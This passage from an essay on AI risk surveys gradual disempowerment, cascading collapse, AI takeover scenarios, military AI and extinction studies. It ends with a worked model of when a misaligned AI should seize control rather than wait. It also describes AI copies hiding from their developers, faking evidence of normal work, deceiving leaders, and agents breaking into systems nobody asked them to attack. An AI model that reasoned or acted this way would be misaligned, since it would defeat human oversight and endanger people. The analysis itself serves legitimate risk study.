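| Tax from profits and other capital income | 120 (40%) | 540 (90%) |

Suppose a programme of schools and clinics costs 15 billion a year and raises wages by a tenth. Before automation, it brings in 18 billion of extra tax and pays for itself. After automation, it brings in 6 billion, so the treasury loses 9 billion a year on it.

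Automation would also shift bargaining power from workers to firms. Before automation, a month-long general strike would cost the government 15 billion in wage tax, or 5% of its annual revenue, and more once idle factories stopped making profits. After automation, it would cost 5 billion, less than 1% of revenue, and the factories would keep running. Meanwhile, the potential loss if firms threatened to move a tenth of their profits abroad would grow from 4% of revenue to 9%.

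Citizens need not become poorer when their take-home pay falls from 420 billion to 140 billion. The government could replace the missing 280 billion and still have 320 billion left, more than its entire previous budget. But two-thirds of citizens' income would then come from a government with little financial reason to keep paying it.

This is a change in incentives, but governments don't act on financial incentives alone. They already support children, pensioners and people too ill to work. In the forum discussion of *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, one reader asks why modern economies support so many people who contribute nothing to them, and another answers that the people who do contribute care about those who don't. That concern could continue after labour is no longer needed, but self-interest would no longer reinforce it, and far fewer people would have the economic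 power to act on it.

### Why one loss could lead to others

Each system could correct the others, for example if governments taxed AI firms or voters punished governments that neglected them, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this influence can also do harm. The tobacco industry, for instance, spent decades using its money to influence both laws and public attitudes. AI companies already have reasons to oppose some regulation, and as they grow richer they could spend more on lobbying and on persuading the public that automation is desirable.

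A remedy in one area can also increase the danger in another. Redistribution would protect people who had lost their wages, but it would make them depend on the state just as it stopped needing them. Letting officials keep harmful AI content out of public life would also give them power over what citizens read. The forum discussion describes the result as a "shell game" in which each specialist assumes that some system outside their field will solve the problem. An economist might count on the government, for example, and a political scientist on voters.

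Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could become effectively irreversible because people would need influence to regain control. The process weakens their usual means of influence, which are money, votes, public argument and, as a last resort, revolt. Restricting AI would also mean giving up wealth, which gives companies a reason to evade restrictions and countries a reason not to adopt them. A country that held back might keep its citizens in charge but end up weaker than its rivals.

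The claim that the loss would be permanent is the hardest part of the argument to check, because it depends on governments no longer needing people, and that has never happened. Governments have taken away rights and property before, but all of them still needed people. The word "gradual" may also mislead. One reader in the forum discussion expects the process to take between a few months and several years, which would leave little time to notice a problem and agree on a response. Kulveit and colleagues believe people can still intervene, but know of no concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

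### Small harms and sudden collapse

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes another way a catastrophe could develop without any AI plotting it. In what she calls an "accumulative" risk, smaller disruptions gradually wear down society's ability to recover, until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which individually minor emissions add up to a major effect. A "decisive" risk, by contrast, is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence destroying humanity in pursuit of some goal.

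Her argument uses systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complicated system affect one another. A small fault can spread when other parts react to it, as when a trading error sets off automated sales across a market. Each failure puts more strain on the parts that still work, and past some threshold the whole system changes abruptly. Political reactions can also spread trouble. If citizens resist surveillance and the government responds with more of it, each side makes the other's behaviour worse.

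Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for the harms that have built up by then:

- **Manipulation:** AI assistants deliver personalised propaganda and adjust it to each person's reactions, until rational public debate is almost impossible.
- **Insecurity:** criminals turn hacked household devices into networks that attack power grids, small laboratories use AI to design pathogens, and people can no longer tell real documents from fakes.
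- **Surveillance and erosion of Trust:** democracies and dictatorships both monitor their citizens, who start to censor themselves.
- **Economic destabilisation:** automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and rival American and Chinese blocs run separate financial systems.
- **Rights infringement:** automated profiling treats some groups unfairly, and constant data collection leaves little privacy.

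Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, and riots follow. After years of fabricated news, people don't trust one another enough to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The numbers in this story are not forecasts.

Society breaks down in Kasirzadeh's scenario, whereas the society that Kulveit and colleagues describe might work very well without being under anyone's control. Warning signs of the first would include data breaches and market crashes, while signs of the second could look like economic growth and efficient public services. A measure that reduced one danger might increase the other. For example, a government that gave more capable AI systems control of its power grid might prevent a blackout but become more dependent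 on those systems.

One objection to Kasirzadeh's account is that humanity has survived the collapse of earlier civilisations. She answers that the modern world is far more connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a shock can reach the whole world, but most institutions survived it, so it is weak evidence for a collapse without recovery. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh thinks this complexity makes the account more realistic, and wants a network of agencies to monitor different sectors and share their findings. But until someone identifies the thresholds at which these harms would cause collapse, almost any bad news about AI could count as support for the theory.

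### Would the owners of AI stay in control?

Critics ask why humans would lose power if people still own the machines. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes by a sympathetic critic, argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income will go to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, competition from new copies might push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever remained. Rich people would still decide which films and ideas to pay for, even if AI produced them all. Power would be extremely concentrated, but some humans would still be in charge.

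The critic finds it especially hard to see how the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of the main AI companies could lose power if their systems were aligned, because their advisers would warn them and there would be few enough of them to make a deal. The critic guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

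Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts that owning everything at the start would be enough for humans to keep power in a competitive AI economy. His example is the English landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, made the same comparison in an interview with Robert Wiblin, and added that kings who once held absolute power became figureheads.

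These precedents show that wealth and titles don't guarantee lasting control. But the aristocrats lost power to people who had their own interests and wanted it. English kings didn't give up their power quietly either. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I, and his son James II lost his throne in a revolution. The comparison therefore fits a struggle for power at least as well as a gradual, unnoticed loss of control.

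Property rights protect owners only if a state enforces them, so owners would need the state to keep doing so. It is also unclear whom a well-aligned government AI system would obey. If it served the president personally, the country would be close to a dictatorship. If it followed the institution's rules and interests, it might do so faithfully while the officials who work there had little influence over it.

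In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one reader thinks a complete loss of human power is unlikely if developers can prevent serious deception by their AI systems, those systems have no strong legal rights, and no all-out global war breaks out. One of Kulveit's co-authors replies that serious disempowerment could happen without any of these conditions failing completely. The co-author expects the limits on legal rights to weaken first, which would matter because an AI that can own property no longer needs a human owner. The co-author also cares about gradual disempowerment partly because it could make a deliberate takeover more likely. The reader remains doubtful, arguing that companies mostly act in their shareholders' interests even though few shareholders understand what the companies do. The reader asks how all the shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and why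 no politician could win an election by promising to feed people instead of building more AI.

The critical notes themselves contain one of the more concrete stories of how everyone could lose. In it, about twenty leading AI companies compete, and their systems don't seek power but don't fully share their users' interests either. Customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down long-term dangers. People come to think it is fine for AI systems to spend resources on their own aims, and adopt political beliefs that justify this. Those who object keep their wealth for a while, but they start fewer AI companies and their share of the economy shrinks. This resembles the first part of Christiano's 2019 essay, except that the systems are somewhat better behaved.

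The critic doubts that such a middling level of alignment would last. Meanwhile, millions of AIs would be researching the problem, and they would probably either fix the remaining faults or be misaligned enough to sabotage the work. A slow process would also give people time to study it and respond, so the critic would postpone most work on it. That advice makes sense only if people keep the ability to respond, which Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose.

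Handing decisions to AI could also be good for people. The critic points out that humans are often selfish and incompetent, and that well-aligned systems might serve their interests better. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* similarly holds that humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. But if only a few owners benefit, the danger may remain. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, another forum post, warns of a static society with a permanent ruling caste, whose members would have less reason to care about anyone else. According to the post, this would make slow AI catastrophes more likely, so rule by owners might lead to wider disempowerment.

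### Would people fight back?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička criticised both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for describing societies that slide toward disaster almost without resistance. He argued that they include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as job losses leading to a protest movement that wins restrictions on AI. He therefore thought they underestimate the chance of a major social conflict.

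People respond to what they believe about a technology as well as its actual effects. A rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers withdraw their money, and workers who blame AI for layoffs may organise against it even if the real cause was bad management. Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, who attacked textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters, who broke threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers have gone on strike over the use of AI, activists have held hunger strikes, and others have tried to sabotage training data. AI may also displace skilled professionals, who are often good at organising.

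Jedlička imagines two hostile camps. "AI loyalists" depend on the industry for their living or have grown attached to AI companions. Their opponents have lost work, status or freedom. He also doubts that all countries would decline in the same way, because the European Union's employment protections might soften the shock and the Chinese Communist Party can control both the spread of AI and public discussion of it.

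His term "social singularity" plays on "technological singularity", the idea of a threshold beyond which AI progress transforms everything. A social singularity is an upheaval that happens because people expect that threshold to come. The reaction has to be strong enough to redirect the development or use of AI, so ordinary protest doesn't qualify. The forecast of a technological singularity could then frighten people into preventing it. But the upheaval might also fail, and a government that crushed it could leave the existing order stronger.

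Jedlička argues convincingly that the change would not be smooth, but he exaggerates how passive people are in these accounts. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes riots and wars, and her diagram of accumulating risk shows temporary recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts and revolution, and explain why automation might weaken them. The historical examples show that resistance is likely but don't show that it works, and Jedlička himself notes that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived.

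In the tax example, a month's strike threatens at least 5% of the government's revenue before automation and less than 1% afterwards, so resistance would have the best chance early on, when the harm might still seem too small to fight about. Early unrest could also backfire by giving governments a reason to automate the police. Jedlička accepts that events might follow the gradual accounts for a long time before a revolt broke out. He presents his mechanisms as possibilities and does not estimate how likely any of them is.

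### How much have people already handed over?

Officials could give up control one decision at a time because each piece of an AI's advice seems sensible. In *AI may not take over the world*, Hochman (2026) invents an AI system called Solomon, which begins by reducing traffic jams in Tel Aviv. When officials want to halve road deaths, it recommends automatic speed limits in cars. When they want no deaths at all, it recommends a ban on driving. They let it read private messages to prevent terrorism, because a method that respected privacy would be 40% less effective. Solomon has no desires, and the officials get into trouble by setting absolute goals without considering what they would have to give up. The story illustrates how this could happen, but it is not evidence that real officials behave this way.

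Figures on AI adoption can't settle whether people are losing control, because they count use and are a poor measure of how much authority AI has. A company counts as an adopter whether its staff polish e-mails with a chatbot or its software chooses its suppliers. Kulveit and colleagues therefore proposed measuring the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and what share of GDP they produce. For governments, they suggested tracking the role of AI in policy, courts and security forces, along with the complexity of new laws.

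The cited long-run figures for labour's share of US GDP showed no large shift away from human work. But those figures predate the AI agents of 2026, and pay is an imperfect measure of control. Labour's share could remain stable whether AI helps workers decide or people earn salaries for approving what software has already decided.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides closer evidence about individuals. It studies real chatbot use to examine whether AI leaves people with a distorted view of reality or with value judgements that are not really their own. The researchers don't treat deference as harmful in itself, since the AI may be right, but they see a possible link to gradual disempowerment. Before people have to compete with independent AI agents, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects values that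 people working alone would not have chosen, important work could drift away from human values while humans still put their names to it.

Researchers can't tell from a study of conversations who really makes the decisions in a ministry or a boardroom. They would need to follow decisions over time and record how often people reject an AI's advice, and whether they have reasons of their own when they accept it. A high acceptance rate would be ambiguous, because people ought to accept good advice. Researchers would learn more by finding out whether the institution could still overrule the system, or do without it, after relying on it for several years.

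## Could AI win an open conflict with humanity?

If people could no longer overrule an AI system by ordinary means, they might try to shut it down by force, and the system might resist. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky asks who would win. He supposes that AI systems across the world coordinate to overthrow humanity, and leaves aside why they would. By "defeat" he means that they could kill, enslave or forcibly confine everyone, not just manipulate people or leave them badly informed.

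### Strength in numbers

Bostrom imagined a machine so much cleverer than people that it could invent weapons no army could resist. Karnofsky thinks AI could win without being cleverer than people. He assumes systems that can do anything a skilled person can do remotely from a computer, and argues that there could soon be a huge number of them.

His estimate relies on the fact that training a model takes far more computation than running it. Using figures from a report by Cotra, he assumes that training takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations a second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time, or about 300 million years. The developer could therefore use the computing power that trained the model to run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is over 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and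 about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, and find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

The result is sensitive to these figures. If training took only 10²⁶ calculations and running a copy took as much computation as before, the estimate would fall to about 32,000 copies for a year, closer to the staff of a large company than the population of a country. On the other hand, developers usually own more hardware than one training run needs.

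The copies would also need machines that people couldn't switch off. Karnofsky suggests they would set up a "headquarters", a property where they could safely run servers and build equipment. Human allies might buy or rent it for them, so that on paper it belonged to people. Or the copies might stay on a company's servers and fake evidence that they were doing their normal work. Once a headquarters had enough weapons and allies, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

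Money seems easier to get, since each copy might have the skills of a highly paid scientist, software engineer or financial trader. Karnofsky thinks their "virtual economy" could become at least as big as the human one. But 300 million new traders would mostly compete with one another, and the price of any work a computer can do would fall as the supply grew. Governments can also freeze the AI's bank accounts, at least until it holds territory of its own, and they can then blockade that territory.

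The most important assumption is that the AI systems would coordinate. Karnofsky argues that rival systems would not keep one another in check if they shared goals that differed from ours and were willing to work together. That is true, but it restates the assumption. If half of the 300 million copies stayed loyal to humans, people would have 150 million expert defenders.

He expects some warning signs, but thinks a revolt could spread too quickly for people to act on them. He also doubts that people would be safe if they built only a few human-level systems. Most of the world's computers would then be used for other things, and a single escaped AI could rent or hack them with little competition. He describes this situation as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks," a phrase he borrows from the researcher Carl Shulman.

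Karnofsky compares the AI systems to a fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. The comparison makes the danger easier to take seriously, but it also shows that the attackers would start with no territory, factories or hands. The outcome would therefore depend on how much damage they could do through a network connection and how soon they could act by other means.

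### Attacks on computer networks

Of the ways an AI could fight humanity, attacking computers would require the least physical help. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control. He thought this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and more as AI improved. He reasoned from the Hugging Face attack in July, in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He argued that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could have caused a catastrophe. The warning was part of his case for a three-step plan to slow AI development.

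Damage of a few hundred billion dollars would be less than 1% of the world's annual output, a severe economic shock rather than a conquest. The greater danger is to other systems that depend on the internet. Ortutay (2026), in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, lists electrical grids, water systems, transport and banks as possible targets. She recalls that in 2024 a faulty update from one cybersecurity firm grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world. That disruption was accidental, with nobody trying to undo the repairs.

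Security specialists disagree about whether an AI could go much further. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel, who thinks that swarms can already cause many billions in damage and could have a global effect by breaking into only a few widely used software suppliers. Numa Dhamani of iVerify considers taking over the whole internet nearly impossible because it consists of so many separate networks and technologies. She also asks what "take over" would mean in practice. Greg Notch of Expel calls the idea far-fetched and says its supporters don't show how it could be done in reality.

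The main limit on a swarm of AI agents may be the cost of running its model. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute told Sabin that an ordinary botnet costs its owner little once it has hijacked other people's devices, whereas AI agents need a model and the computing power to run it. If they use a commercial model, its provider can notice and cut them off. If they use a free one, somebody has to pay for the computers. Lee calls this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". A hijacked camera or router could help a swarm reach new targets but couldn't run a large model. A swarm that controlled a data centre would be much less constrained, which is why several takeover scenarios begin inside an AI company.

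By September 2026, criminals and government hackers were using groups of AI agents to automate attacks. According to Sabin, researchers at the company Calif had used AI to help build a worm that could take over accounts on the messaging service WeChat and spread to the victim's contacts without anyone clicking on anything. People chose the targets in these cases, whereas OpenAI's agents chose some of their own, but during a hacking test with their safety filters off. Vishal Misra, a professor of computing, told Ortutay that the agents had done exactly what they were trained to do and that the security around the test was extremely lax.

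His point is relevant to whether the agents had rebelled, but it is less reassuring about their abilities, since a swarm could wreck a power grid while faithfully pursuing an assigned goal. The incident doesn't show whether agents could keep control of the systems they broke into. Engineers would disconnect machines, restore backups and replace stolen passwords, and the swarm would have to keep overcoming those efforts for weeks.

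### From the internet to the government

The scenario Christiano described to Patel in November 2026 goes further than Amodei's. In it, agents take over their own company and eventually the US government. Häggström writes that Christiano finds this plausible within 6 to 12 months unless people act very quickly, though he stresses that the timing is highly uncertain.

The short timetable depends on AI automating AI research. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that within six months of that research being fully automated, algorithms might improve more than they had in the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was invented. He believed this would produce superintelligence. Without better alignment, he expected people to permanently lose control of it, and he thought most people could die.

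In that September statement he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Two months later he told Patel that the risk of a takeover within a year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slowed down. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one reason for the change was the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced in about a month.

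Christiano had described his September figures as subjective beliefs rather than the output of a model, so the rise mainly reflects how much recent progress impressed him. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying that people urgently need to find out whether AI that could overthrow the government is three, six or twelve months away.

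He also thinks a company would find it hard to stop halfway. Constantin reports his claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently gained access to the systems of OpenAI and Anthropic and could have taken most of their work on algorithms. If a company paused because its newest model seemed dangerous, a rival country might steal the model or the methods and carry on. People might then face a hostile system they had not built and could not switch off.

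Billions of capable agents in control of the internet could stop payments, cut off communications and threaten blackouts. That pressure might well bring down a government. It is less clear whether the agents could then rule, because they would need people to obey them or machines that could replace those people.

### Three ways to get an army

In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026), a former commander of a US military company, makes the most detailed objection to this last step. Steckler argues that an AI would need to seize the weapons armies already have, build its own, or get commanders to stand down.

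An AI would have difficulty seizing weapons because people usually operate them, guard them and keep them off the internet. The United States has over two million troops and roughly 750 bases abroad. Steckler was responsible for about $400 million of attack helicopters, drones and other equipment, and he says an AI swarm with total control of the internet and the power grid could have disabled virtually none of it. Most drones that armies call "AI-enabled" have human pilots and use narrow software, and somebody still has to switch them on or load them onto a catapult.

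Militaries also change slowly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. Steckler therefore doubts that rivalry with China would suddenly make the US military dependent on AI.

However, an attacker could weaken an army without disabling every helicopter, because armies need fuel, spare parts, pay and orders, and some of these depend on civilian networks. A unit cut off from them would become less useful each week. It would still be armed, though, and soldiers who knew they were fighting a machine would improvise.

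If an AI built its own weapons, manufacturing would be the limiting factor. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out. More intelligence would shorten the design work, but a factory also needs raw materials, precision tools and repeated tests. Progress also does not simply follow the number of researchers. Scientists publish over a hundred times as many papers a year as they did about seventy years ago, but discoveries have not accelerated similarly, so 300 million artificial researchers might achieve much less than one would expect from their number.

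Those who take the scenario seriously reply that AIs doing research would think and share results much faster than people, and that costs in many industries fall predictably as investment and experience grow. An AI might also choose simpler weapons, such as small drones, which are far easier to make than fighter jets. If it already ran the factories, it could start with existing designs.

Robots would matter even if they never fought. The forum post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI would need humanoid robots mainly to operate machinery designed for people. The AI would be most vulnerable while building them, because an outside attack could still stop it. Patel reports that in November 2026 the researcher Ege Erdil predicted that by the following year AI could control robots well enough to do simple physical tasks,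 such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed, but repairing a power station is much harder.

An AI might avoid these problems by getting armies not to fight. It could threaten or deceive political leaders into ordering their forces to stand down, or gain control of something so dangerous, such as a nuclear arsenal, that nobody dared to resist. An order to stand down would work only if subordinates obeyed it, and a leader who suddenly surrendered to an AI might soon lose power.

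Steckler concedes that none of these obstacles is insurmountable, but he argues that an AI would have to overcome so many of them that success is improbable. If there were five independent obstacles, each with an even chance of stopping the AI, it would have about a 3% chance of getting past them all. But a system clever enough to overcome one would probably do better against the others too. It also might not need to overcome every obstacle, since it could fail to seize weapons but still build them. Steckler's argument is much stronger against a takeover in 2027 than against one after decades of automation.

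### Armies that automate themselves

An AI would have less to seize or build if armed forces gave it weapons and a place in the chain of command. Some critics think talk of doomsday distracts from military uses of AI. Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), an interview with Robert Sparrow, opens with the complaint that AI already helps direct weapons with minimal human oversight.

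Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That is an average of one every 86 seconds. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, while Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, but a person who has to approve targets at that pace may have little chance to check them.

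False information can be dangerous even when people control all the weapons. In an opinion piece, *The Real Danger Of AI*, Johnstone (2026) relays a CNN report from September that US forces scrambled to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly stated that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military planes were apparently already in the air when people discovered the mistake, which "almost started a war", according to CNN's report. As far as anyone knows, no AI intended this. But a misaligned system that wrote intelligence reports could make a false claim like this on purpose and lead two nuclear powers to use force against each other.

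People caught that error because the report had to pass through several of them before it could lead to an attack. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) argues that one hack or illegal order can't take over a whole army today, because soldiers can sometimes refuse to obey. If autonomous systems replace them, a single hacker, coup plotter or misaligned system at the top could control a decisive share of the army.

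Torges suggests copying the safeguards that nuclear states have developed for a similar problem. Armies could use cryptography to confirm that orders are genuine, and limit how much of the force any one part of the network can reach. They could also require more than one party to approve an attack, or build in a refusal to carry out illegal orders. Commanders have good reason to want secure orders and divided networks because these protect their own control, but they often resist checks on what they may order. Those checks would matter most in a case like the Chinese ship, where a real commander could give an authenticated order because of a false report.

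The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone programmes. It aims to have the command operating by 1 October 2027, according to an internal memo that DefenseScoop reported on in December 2026. The Science Diplomat reported that on 21 November 2026, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. If both timetables hold, the command will have been operating for a year before the text is finished.

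This weakens Steckler's assurance that armed forces will stay slow, since a war or an arms race can speed up decisions that would otherwise take decades. It also suggests that the danger is better measured by how many of a country's drones could attack if every human operator refused than by how many drones the country owns. It does not show that an AI could seize an army today.

### Engineered disease and the RAND study

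Disease could kill far more people than drones, and an AI would not need an army to use it. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, examined this possibility in a study of whether AI could cause human extinction, which he summarises in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025). His team hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then tried to disprove this, considering only whether an AI could succeed and not whether it would try.

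The team found that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive the blasts, the radiation and the nuclear winter. Ordinary climate change probably wouldn't kill everyone either, since people could move towards the poles. But the team found that a few hundred megatons of greenhouse gases much more powerful than carbon dioxide could make the whole planet uninhabitable, if an AI could get industry to produce them without international monitors noticing.

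They also judged pandemics a plausible extinction threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. A combination of diseases might come closer to killing everyone, but communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find another way to reach them.

An AI would face practical limits well before that point. A pathogen designed on a computer still has to be made and tested, which requires laboratories, materials and experiments on living things. This work takes time however fast the designer thinks. An AI without robots would have to get people to do it, and some of them might realise what it was for. In 2026 the more immediate concern was that people would use AI to help make biological weapons, which Amodei listed among the serious risks in his September essay. No known epidemic has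 come from an AI system acting on its own.

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it
- control of the physical systems involved, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to keep going after human society had collapsed

Even in a study of physical destruction, the AI has to deceive people first, through persuasion and concealment, so the most violent takeover would also require the skills needed for a covert one.

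The study is less reassuring than it may sound, because the team could not rule out extinction and an AI could defeat humanity without causing it. If a war or an epidemic left a billion people alive but unable to resist, Vermeer's team would count that as survival, whereas Karnofsky would count it as defeat.

### Could AI manage without people?

Vermeer's last condition may be the hardest to meet. AI runs on chips that wear out, in buildings that need electricity, cooling and repairs. New chips come from factories that cost billions of dollars and depend on suppliers in many countries. An AI that killed the people who do this work would soon lose the hardware it runs on, and a large cyberattack on power grids would endanger the AI's own computers.

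AI's dependence on computers gives people some leverage in an open conflict. Power workers could refuse to supply a data centre, and governments could stop shipments of chips or bomb the factories that make them. These actions would also hurt people, especially once AI ran hospitals and payments, but a society can survive for a while without the computers that an AI needs to run.

An AI that needed people to maintain its machines might still be able to conquer them, since conquerors have long depended on the people they conquered. If it controlled food, money or weapons, it could pay people to do the work or force them to. Existing chips would last for some years, which might be long enough to build robots that could make more. The AI's dependence on people is therefore a strong argument against early extermination but a weaker one against early conquest. It also suggests that the danger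 from disease depends on progress in robotics, because a pathogen would be much more useful to an AI once robots could replace the people it killed.

### Two stories in which a hidden phase ends in force

Two widely read accounts describe how an AI might deal with this problem. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, is a narrative forecast that, as 80,000 Hours describes it, goes from the present to human-level AI by 2027 and an AI takeover by 2030. According to 80,000 Hours interviewer Luisa Rodriguez, it had more than a million readers within weeks of its release, and Vice President JD Vance was one of them. In one of its two endings, called "race", an American company finds evidence that its best system is misaligned but keeps using it for fear of falling behind China.

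*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes a story about Sable, an AI that escapes from its developer unnoticed and has to find its own resources.

| | *AI 2027*, "race" ending | The story of Sable |
|---|---|---|
| How the AI escapes control | It designs a successor that shares its aims, and the government comes to trust that successor | It copies itself out of the company |
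| What it gains while hidden | Influence over leaders, robot factories and automated armies | Money, computing power and human helpers |
| First use of force | Engineered diseases in 2030, followed by drones that hunt down survivors | An engineered plague that people don't trace to an AI |
| When covert becomes open | At the moment of attack, when robots can already replace people | Long after the plague, once Sable no longer needs people |

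In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese governments build most of what the AI needs to win. Each fears the other, so each lets its AI systems expand the robot economy and the armed forces. The systems then strike a bargain with each other, which their governments mistake for a peace agreement. By the time the AI systems attack, people have very little left to fight with.

Sable uses force much earlier, while it still depends on people. The plague makes people depend on Sable in turn, because they need AI to find treatments and robots to do the work of those who have died. They give it more computing power to save lives. The killing is therefore part of the covert phase, and anyone who watched only for an open attack would miss it.

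Both stories assume an AI far more capable than the systems in Karnofsky's argument. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an essay that Yudkowsky and Soares helped write, defends that assumption partly by pointing to Go. In a single year, AI went from never winning a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. But Go has fixed rules, and a program can practise by playing against itself, whereas nobody can practise causing an epidemic or defeating a government that way. Christiano replies, in his interview with Patel, that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could end up with abilities that people would have very little chance of controlling.

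In *AI 2027* the AI attacks when it is almost certain to win, and Sable attacks in a way that nobody recognises, so neither story includes a long war. If an AI behaved like this, people would have no battle to prepare for.

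## When would an AI fight instead of staying hidden?

Sable and the systems in *AI 2027* stay hidden until they are almost sure to get away with using force. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* explains this patience as part of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI with unwelcome aims benefits from cooperating only until it is strong enough to win. Until then, its cooperation should become more convincing as it grows more capable, because it better understands what people want to see.

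The argument for staying hidden depends on the AI having time to wait. A single AI far ahead of its rivals may have that time, but a commercial model in 2026 may have only months before its developer replaces it.

### When waiting stops paying

Suppose an AI system with its own aims is deciding whether to try to take control now or later. If it tries now, it succeeds with probability p. If it tries later, it succeeds with probability q, which is higher because it expects to have more access and ability by then. But it can only try later if its aims survive the wait, which happens with probability s. In the meantime, its developers might retrain it, replace it or discover its plans. If it cares only about winning, it should act now when p is greater than s × q.

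Suppose, as a made-up example, that p is 5% and q is 40%. If s is 20%, waiting gives the system an 8% chance of eventually winning, which is better than the 5% chance from acting now, so it should wait. If s is only 10%, waiting gives it a 4% chance, so it does better to act at once, even though it will fail 19 times out of 20. A scheduled retraining run could lower s in this way without making the system any stronger or more hostile.

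Several updates in a row have the same effect as one drastic one. If a system's aims have a 50% chance of surviving each update, they have a 12.5% chance of surviving three. Multiplying that by 40% gives 5%, so the system would be indifferent between acting now and waiting for the fourth.

An AI system pursuing an aim needs that aim to survive, but not necessarily its own software. If it expected its successor to share its aims, it could let its developers delete it without a struggle. The easier it is for AI systems to influence their successors, the less reason any one of them has to fight.

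In the model so far, failure is no worse for the system than retraining. Suppose instead that the system values winning at 100 points, retraining at 0 and a failed attempt at −2, perhaps because the developer then removes the same aims from other models too. Acting now is worth 5 − (0.95 × 2), or 3.1 points. Waiting, with s at 10%, is worth 0.1 × (40 − 0.6 × 2), or about 3.9.

| Chance that its aims survive (s) | Extra cost of failing | Value of acting now | Value of waiting | Better plan |
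|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 5 | 8 | Wait |
| 10% | 0 | 5 | 4 | Act now |
| 10% | 2 | 3.1 | 3.9 | Wait |

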